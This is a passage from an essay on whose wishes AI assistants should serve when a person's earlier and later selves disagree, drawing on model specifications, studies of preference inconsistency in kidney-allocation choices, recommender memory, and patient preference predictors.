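The new Model Spec gives the clearest guidance on authority, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI describes two ways a model can fail. It can optimise for "immediate approval" and so be least useful where people most need help, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants and substitute its judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked or to a chance to think. A model can point out, for example, that she might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

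Suppose the 25-year-old asks an assistant to draft the agreement for the farmhouse studio. The assistant could remind her that she expects to regret signing, and suggest an exit clause. If she still wants the original agreement, it should draft that. Under the rule, her considered wishes take priority over her first impulse, but her wishes at 65 have no authority of their own and matter only as something for her to think about now.

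Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This complaint seems to apply to the angry email, because someone who regrets an email the next morning usually has the same values as the night before and is calmer, much like the customer who learns that her new television lacks the resolution she wanted. The woman with the studio, however, may reflect carefully at 25 and again at 65 and reach opposite conclusions. Telling the assistant to help her reflect doesn't settle which conclusion should take priority, though in practice it favours the first, because she is 25 when she asks.

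In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues tell Claude that when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, it should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. But Parfit thought that great imprudence could be a serious wrong that autonomy doesn't protect. The constitution doesn't reject his argument, but on this point it is closer to the ordinary belief that people may take risks with their own lives. A man of 40 who asks Claude to recommend a cigar should probably get a recommendation, perhaps with a brief mention of the risk to his lungs.

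A harder case is a user who has given two explicit, conflicting instructions at different times, like the woman in Carroll and colleagues' example who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and then orders a burger. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction normally supersedes an earlier one from the same person, and Mowshowitz reports that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. So she would normally get the burger, and an assistant in the position of the young Russian's wife would let him keep his land. This resembles the present-aim theory, because each self is in charge while it is speaking. The default is sensible, since people constantly correct themselves when they talk to a chatbot, but it means a user can't reliably bind herself just by asking. She would need an app whose developer had written in the restriction,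 because developers' instructions rank above users'.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, instead of starting from the user's preferences. A pensions adviser, for instance, has to explain what a client stands to lose at 65 even if the client would rather not hear it. That duty doesn't depend on which of the client's selves has authority. But the people negotiating the standards would have to decide how hard an adviser should press a client who has listened and still wants to spend the money, which would reopen the disagreement over which self has authority.

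### What the assistants do

Written instructions are only indirect evidence of how an assistant behaves. OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of how models should behave, using prompts written to probe each statement and a developer's own model to judge the answers. That standard should be the easiest for a developer to meet, but the study still found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The models are now more than a year old, and a general figure can't show how well any of them serves a user's interests in old age.

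A direct test would measure how an assistant weighs present benefits against later ones when it gives advice. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh came fairly close in 2024 by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Both models were less patient than people usually are, though they were more patient when the questions were in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense for future events. Because the models' patience varied with the language of the question, it is unlikely to reflect a settled view about later selves.

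We can infer little from these results about the advice current assistants give. Both models are long out of date, and Goli and Singh asked them to answer as survey respondents, not as advisers. A model that answers impatiently as a respondent could still give cautious advice. A better test would have the assistant advise a particular person and vary the later benefit until the advice changed. If the assistant recommended that she give up 100 units of welfare at 25 only if she was certain to receive at least 150 at 65, it would be giving her welfare at 65 two-thirds as much weight as her welfare at 25. The test would have to use welfare, not money, and vary how much the person expects to change, to separate a connectedness discount from pure time preference.

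### Old data and the person it describes

An assistant with a memory can also draw on what its user has said and done before. This makes its answers more useful, but it also lets the user's earlier self help shape what the present one sees.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the reader's news feed may keep showing stories about the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks why last month's behaviour should carry more authority than a person's deliberate request today. People watch a video to the end because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or want to check whether it is true, and watch time doesn't show which.

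Giving recent behaviour more weight to compensate for old data can make this problem worse. Suppose a woman watches videos about music every day for five years, then switches to another subject for 14 days. A system that counts every day equally will give the new subject less than 1 per cent of her profile. A system that reduces each day's weight by 10 per cent for every day that passes will give it about 77 per cent. The first system describes her better if the new subject is her friend's illness, but the second does if she has given up music for gardening. Her viewing record would look the same in both cases, so no formula for weighting it can be right in both.

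A user could say directly what she wants. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see, though it combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. If she asks for less celebrity gossip and then reads all of it, a system that follows her clicks serves what economists call the short-sighted "doer", while a system that follows her request serves the "planner".

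KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new rules, a preference that a model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and it should not use a memory "merely because it is available". When something is unclear or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one that arrives with new bank details.

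These rules are good for a memory that is a few weeks old, but less clearly right for one that is fifteen years old. Suppose the woman tells her assistant at 25 always to put the band first when it plans her weekends, and by 40 she skips most rehearsals and spends Sundays at the allotment. Her instruction is explicit, while the assistant has only inferred that her interests have changed. If it applied the ranking mechanically, it would keep booking rehearsals she had lost interest in. A rule meant to protect her from the assistant's guesses would then give her 25-year-old self authority over her weekends at 40. OpenAI does list outdated context among the risks that a model should weigh. The natural solution is to ask her whether the old instruction still stands, but that only works if the assistant notices that the instruction may be out of date.

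### When answers change from one session to the next

Such a change is difficult to notice because people are inconsistent even when their values stay the same. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues measured this inconsistency. The researchers recruited 1,410 people but kept only those who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

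The researchers counted how often people departed from their own usual answer. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 34 to 38 per cent rather than 50, because in six to ten tosses one side usually comes up more often by chance. Participants scored up to 20 per cent, so on the hardest pairs they were more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. Some of these reversals must be momentary, since each pair appeared twice in one sitting and few people revise their moral outlook in that time.

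Carelessness doesn't explain all of the reversals. People were less consistent when they took more features into account, and slightly less consistent when they thought for longer, even after the researchers allowed for how hard the question was. This counts against the idea that a person's considered wishes will be stable.

The researchers also trained a simple model on each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person seemed to be following the same rule throughout. They then divided the participants at the midpoint on both measures:

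| Answers to repeated pairs | Rule inferred from each session | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More stable | 147 |
| More consistent | Less stable | 49 |
| Less consistent | More stable | 55 |
| Less consistent | Less stable | 153 |

AI models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a smaller gap of five points, but only because it was worse for all four groups, especially the consistent people. For the last group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training, in models trained on three of the four sessions that the researchers could test this way. A model of such a person can therefore start to go out of date within days.

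Keswani and colleagues consider whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two or something else. They don't choose one, and they think the answer depends on why the preference changed. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case a system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. If they had instead worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. For people who stayed inconsistent, a system could keep asking until their preferences settled, or follow their current answers and show them where they had contradicted themselves.

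The researchers conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. A chatbot is well placed to collect reasons. For example, a woman might tell it that she stopped going to rehearsals because of a row with the drummer, which her calendar would not show. But reasons would help most with distinguishing a change of mind from fatigue. They would help less in the case of the young Russian, who had excellent reasons for his socialism and in middle age would no doubt have had reasons for keeping his estates.

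### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the study, discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. The study's results do little to promote the company's product, since they show that people's choices can be difficult to predict. A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates which treatment a patient would choose if she were still able to. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014. Theirs would use the way treatment preferences vary with facts such as age and sex to help the relatives and doctors who now have to guess. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people who decide for incapacitated patients predicted the patients' wishes correctly only about 68 per cent of the time.

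The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 to relying on bare statistics about other people. If most women of a patient's age and background refuse a ventilator, she is more likely to refuse one too, but that isn't her reason for refusing. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested instead training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as her emails, and on records of her earlier choices. This partly answers the objection, because the prediction would draw on what she cared about. But a language model can also produce fluent reasons that she never had, and she can no longer correct it.

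The findings on unstable choices suggest a limit to how accurate any such program can be. If a person gives her usual answer to a hard question 80 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Choosing a treatment for oneself may be easier or harder than choosing between strangers who need a kidney, so the figure may differ there. But anyone who tests a predictor should also ask each person the same question twice. Otherwise, a score of 75 per cent could mean that the program is poor, or that it is nearly as accurate as people's inconsistency allows.

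A predictor would also change the balance between a patient's earlier and later selves. An advance directive covers only the situations its author thought of, and in other situations her doctors have to pay attention to how she is now. A program trained on decades of her letters could predict her choice about every antibiotic and feeding tube, but all of its predictions would be based on the years before she was ill. For someone in a permanent coma, that is what the orthodox legal standard calls for. For the woman with dementia who has pneumonia and enjoys her garden, it would extend her earlier self's authority to decisions she never made. Her doctors could correct for this by adding recent evidence, such as what makes her smile and which foods she pushes away. They would then have to decide how much weight the program should give the last six months relative to the previous sixty years.
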